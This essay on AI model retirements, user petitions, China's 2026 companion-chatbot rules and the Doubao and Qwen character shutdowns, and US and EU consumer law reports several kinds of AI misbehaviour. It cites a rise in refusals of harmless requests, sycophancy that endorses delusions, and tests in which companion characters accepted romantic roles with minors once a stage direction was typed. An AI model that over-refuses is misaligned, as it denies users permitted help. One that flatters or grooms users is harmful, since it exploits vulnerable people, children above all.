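Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and did not commit to doing the same for other models. By Kreps and Wilson's reasoning, such an exception invites other users to ask for one. Supporters of Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for one in the petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*, which had 1,195 signatures at one count. They wanted the company to keep to its earliest retirement date of 29 September 2026 and its 60 days' notice, and then to keep the model permanently or publish its weights. Another petition, *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5*, cited Anthropic's research on emotion concepts inside the model as a reason to preserve access. Some supporters considered the model a companion, and one wrote "I haven't stopped grieving", according to IBTimes UK's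 *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*.

Anthropic had kept both promises cited in the first petition, but it still ended API access to the model on 30 November, after giving developers notice on 30 September. The protest was much smaller than the one over GPT-4o, possibly because people trusted Anthropic to preserve the weights, or because fewer people used the model.

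The Opus 3 exception did not conflict with safety, since Anthropic considered Opus 3 its most aligned model at the time of its release. A lab that retires a model because the model harms people should say from the start that it will keep the weights for research but will not make the same exception.

### Binding a lab to its mistakes

The main objection to precommitment is that it protects bad decisions as well as good ones. If OpenAI had faced a penalty in April 2025 for reversing any update, it would have had a reason to leave the sycophantic version running. A promise never to loosen the rules for routing sensitive conversations would also have made it harder to fix the false alarms.

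A firm commitment can still allow exceptions. Economists define a rule as a plan that a policymaker sets in advance, and it can include different responses to different events. When a lab introduces a restriction, it could publish what evidence would lead it to reverse the restriction, who will judge that evidence and when. Any penalty for reversing it would then apply only outside those conditions. A lab should always be free to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

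A lab might promise to review a new crisis filter after 90 days. Clinicians would examine 500 randomly chosen conversations that the filter had interrupted, and the lab would loosen the filter if more than half of them showed no sign of distress. The lab would also reconsider the filter if the new model did worse than the old one in simulated crises. Complaints could show the reviewers where to look, but their number alone would not justify a change.

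A commitment with vague conditions for reversing a change would do little to constrain a lab. If a lab could reverse a change whenever "user wellbeing" required it, it could justify almost any concession. Staff with growth targets shouldn't decide alone whether the conditions have been met. The board committees under the White House accord could decide this if the labs gave them the job.

Clear conditions would also be fairer to the protesters. GPT-4o's supporters had to show that they were many, and OpenAI answered that they were few. Under published conditions, people who relied on GPT-4o as an accessibility aid could have asked for a proper test of whether the newer models met their needs, and a result in GPT-4o's favor would have counted regardless of how many people relied on it.

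## What happens when the law requires the change?

A lab can't cancel a law the way it can usually cancel a commitment to itself. In July 2026 China's first rules on AI companions took effect, and the country's biggest AI apps shut down characters that users had spent months or years building. US laws on companion chatbots require much less, and a European consumer law gives companies a reason to keep old versions of a service available.

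### What the Chinese rules prohibit

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. The rules cover services offered to the Chinese public that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and tools for study or research are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

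The strictest rule bars companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Adults may still have AI companions, but providers may not make users of any age dependent by "excessively catering to users" and so damage their real relationships. This comes close to a legal ban on the worst effects of sycophancy. Providers must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger.

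A company must assess the safety of such a service before launching it, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must file the results with provincial regulators, and app stores have to check that it has. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a big technology company. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much more serious threat.

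The rules do not define "continuing emotional interaction" precisely. After the regulator published a draft in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final rules exempt ordinary tools, but Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that a writing assistant can become a confidant without being designed as one.

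### Three apps remove their characters

Doubao, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Qwen, made by Alibaba, are general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT. Both also allowed users to create "agents", characters with a chosen name, personality and style of speech. Tencent removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. A few days later, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove theirs too, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). Alibaba disabled Qwen's human-like and user-made characters on 10 July and its other agents by 15 July, the day China's new rules took effect. ByteDance closed Doubao's whole agent feature the same day.

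The companies had 96 days between the publication of the rules and the deadline. ByteDance told Doubao's users on 3 July, leaving them 12 days. The rules require advance notice when a service closes but set no minimum period.

Nobody has published the number of people who lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but many of them never used the characters, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. The only count of characters is from 2024, when Doubao's users had made more than 8 million of them and the app had 26 million monthly users.

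Qwen's users lost their old conversations when the feature closed. Doubao kept its users' conversations readable until 15 October and directed people to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, where they could recreate a character and import messages they had selected by hand. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a long report on users who had lost AI partners, describes a student who couldn't transfer any of her 673 days of conversation because another user had created the character she talked to.

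Article 16 of the rules requires providers to let users copy their chat records, according to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contrary to The Next Web's report that the rules gave users no right to take their data with them. It is debatable whether selecting messages one at a time satisfies that duty when a user has tens of thousands of them. Even a complete transcript does not preserve the character, because the model and memory system behind the character stayed with Doubao.

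### How users protested

By mid-August, consumer platforms had collected nearly 1,000 complaints. Users boycotted Maoxiang and gave it bad reviews, and one man posted 500 grams of cow dung to the company founder's address. Others uninstalled the apps or joined a campaign to phone the authorities and the companies, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some suspected that the rules were partly meant to support the government's policy of encouraging people to have more children, though the article gives no evidence for this.

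冷杉RECORD reports that some users sued. It names no court and describes no ruling, and it warns that much of what users shared about the lawsuits was unverified. So the lawsuits had no known result when it was written.

Many protesters insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their characters and were defending their "digital intellectual property". GPT-4o's supporters also often talked about rights. But Chinese users had an additional reason to avoid talking about love. The rules were written to prevent emotional dependence, so admitting to it would have strengthened the case for the shutdown.

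*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that other users argued that if the problem was children, the apps could verify users' identities or charge for access instead of closing the feature. The companies had not replied publicly by mid-August. Doubao's three-month archive was part of its original announcement, so the protesters had won no concessions.

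One user's experience shows why it is hard to say whether the shutdown was good for people. Chen had built a Doubao character based on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), she became addicted to using it, which made her cling to the past. The rules are meant to prevent this kind of dependence. But when the character disappeared, she grieved, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to build another version on a third service.

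### Did the rules require full removal?

The text of the rules did not require the change, at least for adults. The clearest evidence is that ByteDance kept Maoxiang running and sent Doubao's users there to make new characters. If the rules had banned companions, Maoxiang would have had to close too. Xinhua's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) republished an interview from the newspaper Science and Technology Daily in which Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the information industry, said the rules set limits on user-made agents but did not stop them.

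Companies had to prevent dependence, identify minors and assess their services, which they found hard to do for characters that millions of users had written. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, explained in 冯's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that a character built as a work tool might remember a user's feelings and gradually become a companion, which would bring it under the rules. The platforms could not easily check every character, so they closed the feature to be safe. Officials had also not published detailed standards, so companies could not be sure how much checking would be enough. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that Alibaba was taking its agents offline until it could work out how to comply.

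If reviewing one character cost 10 yuan, reviewing the 8 million characters that Doubao had in 2024 would cost 80 million yuan, or about $12 million, and users could change them the next day. A company might pay this for a profitable feature, but companions earned little. *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (王, 2026), a commentary on the business of AI companions, argues that the rules only triggered the decision to shut the characters down and that poor economics were the real cause. The Chinese company MiniMax earned about $5 from each paying user of its companion apps, compared with $56 from each paying user of Hailuo, one of its productivity tools. Before the shutdown, 王 also expected that losing the characters would hardly affect how much people used Doubao, but ByteDance has released no figures that would test this.

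Officials may also have put private pressure on the companies. *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线* (杨, 2026) reports that officials had briefed the big platforms on the new rules and told them to verify minors' ages and prevent emotional manipulation. It doesn't mention any demand to remove the characters. The three rivals had the same deadline, which could explain why they closed the same feature within about two weeks of each other without coordinating.

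The companies probably chose full removal because it was the cheapest way to be sure they complied. In its notice, Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" and did not mention the rules.

### Where the users went

Users discussed moving to Maoxiang and other companion apps such as Xingye, Zhumengdao and Yuni Neko, and some of the companies behind these apps advertised to attract them. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) concluded that the problems had moved with the users. In Xingye, a new character interrupted the reporter after about ten exchanges to offer a secret document, which cost 4 yuan to unlock. The number Xingye listed for complaints about harmful content was out of service when the reporter called.

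Protection for minors was patchy as well. *AI拟人化新规前夜* (何, 2026) tested ten companion apps just before the rules took effect. All ten had a mode for minors, but only two had any way to verify whether a user was a minor, and none fully blocked intimate relationships. Some characters at first refused to be a minor's boyfriend, then agreed after the tester typed a stage direction saying time had passed and the two had fallen for each other. In Maoxiang's mode for minors, a character accepted the role of "dad" and told the user to share private thoughts only with him.

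Maoxiang has since become stricter. Just Security reports that its mode for minors now offers only four characters, all tutors. But its privacy policy still said in mid-July that the app "may" verify ages, so a child who doesn't say they are a minor might never see that mode.

Maoxiang had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, roughly a hundredth of Doubao's total. There are no public figures for how many people joined it or its rivals after the shutdown, so the overall effect on harm is unknown. The rules may have done Doubao's companion users good if most of them stopped using AI companions. But if most moved to Maoxiang or its rivals, they now use apps that make money from their attachment, whereas Doubao, a general assistant, had little to gain from it.

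Some people left commercial services altogether. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting conversations three days before the closure, and dozens of people reported using it to revive a character. A character run on someone's own computer doesn't give two-hour reminders or have an emergency contact.

When Doubao's deadline arrived on 15 October, ByteDance still hadn't offered a way to move a character with all its memories, according to 爱范儿 (2026), in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去*. In the same week, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States. It still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The article attributes the bankruptcy to lawsuits, regulation and the cost of computing. Character.AI owed law firms about $2.6 million, less than a third of one month's losses, so running the service was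 probably the larger burden, although that figure leaves out any settlements. Its users could also export their chats, but nobody had promised that their characters would survive a sale.

### What US laws require

American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide, sexual content and children. California's SB 243, signed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break every three hours and guard against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue.

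New York has a similar law on disclosure and suicidal users. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on 1 January 2027, go further for minors by restricting manipulative tactics, such as a chatbot acting abandoned when a young user tries to leave. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots. Just Security reported nearly a year later that the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement action.

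None of these laws forbids making an adult dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o for adults under any of them if it met the rules on disclosure and crises. A company can meet most of the requirements by adding a notice, a filter or a timer, so it has little reason to remove a whole feature. But a chatbot could comply fully and still flatter a lonely adult for ten hours a day. Just Security argues that US law should treat emotional dependence as a separate risk, without copying the Chinese system.

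### A European right to leave

European consumer law also protects people when a company changes a service they have paid for. Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 covers digital services supplied over time. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must tell customers about it clearly. If the change makes the service worse for a customer in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice and let the customer end the contract free of charge.

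Customers lose their right to leave under Article 19 if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. This gives companies a legal reason to offer legacy access, even when the old version is less safe. The incentive is probably weak for ChatGPT, because most subscribers pay by the month and can cancel anyway. Someone who paid $20 on 1 February and left when GPT-4o was retired on the 13th could expect about $11 back. The right would be worth more to a customer with a yearly contract.

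GPT-4o's supporters published #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (March 2026) in German, English and French. It tells subscribers to complain first through OpenAI's support chat and save the reply, even if it is automated. After two or three weeks, they can take the case to their national European Consumer Centre, a free service that mediates consumers' disputes with companies in other countries. The Irish centre would usually become involved, because Europeans' contracts are with OpenAI's Irish company. OpenAI doesn't have to take part in the mediation.

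The guide's model letter contrasts the 15 days' notice with Altman's promise of "plenty". It also cites a test in which refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% with GPT-4o to 17.7% with GPT-5.2. An automated system scored the test, but the figure is still useful to the campaign because the directive requires objective evidence that a service has become worse, and a customer's grief would probably not be enough.

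The letter asks OpenAI either to restore GPT-4o or to refund part of the subscription. Article 19 supports the refund much better, since it lets customers leave a service that has changed but not block the change. GPT-4o has not returned to ChatGPT, so the complaints failed in their main aim. Neither OpenAI nor the campaign appears to have announced any refunds, though any individual settlements could easily have stayed private.

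A lab could also argue that removing a dangerous trait is a repair. Article 19 covers only changes beyond those needed to keep a service up to the standard owed to the customer. Courts would have to decide whether a chatbot that endorses delusions falls below that standard.

| Law | Main duty | Could a company restore the old behaviour for adults? |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, and no encouraging dependence at any age | Yes, if it assesses the service and prevents dependence |
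| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, crisis procedures and extra protection for minors | Yes |
| Article 19 of the EU directive | Notice of a harmful change and a right to leave | Yes, and keeping the old version free of charge removes the right to leave |

### Who can still give way?

When the law clearly forbids something, a company can't offer it to appease protesters. Xingye can't lawfully give a 15-year-old a virtual boyfriend, however many one-star reviews it receives. Users who want that changed have to persuade the government. A company that complies also loses fewer customers, because rivals that obey the law have to follow the same rule.

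The legal position was less clear for adults in China. ByteDance could have reopened Doubao's characters to verified adults after a safety assessment, but users couldn't easily tell whether the government or the company had decided to close them. The campaign to phone both suggests that users weren't sure whom to blame. A company can benefit from this confusion by dropping an unprofitable feature and letting people assume the law required it. Regulators benefit too, since they can say they never asked for so much.

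Protest aimed at lawmakers can succeed. Congress repealed the seat-belt interlock rule after American drivers objected to it. Chinese users have far less influence over the officials who wrote these rules, but they might have more success changing the details, because the rules are explicitly interim and some analysts expect the authorities to refine them. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) calls for a clearer definition of the services covered and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. If companies knew exactly which characters were risky, they would have less reason to delete the others.

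Lawmakers could also improve the timetable by applying the ban on virtual partners for minors first, since it is the clearest rule and protects the most vulnerable group, and giving companies longer to assess characters made by adults. They could also set a minimum notice period for closures. If the Chinese rules had required 60 days' notice, ByteDance would have had to decide by 16 May, only five weeks after the rules came out and before anyone knew the detailed standards. A longer notice period would therefore need a later deadline, or companies would have even more reason to close everything at once.
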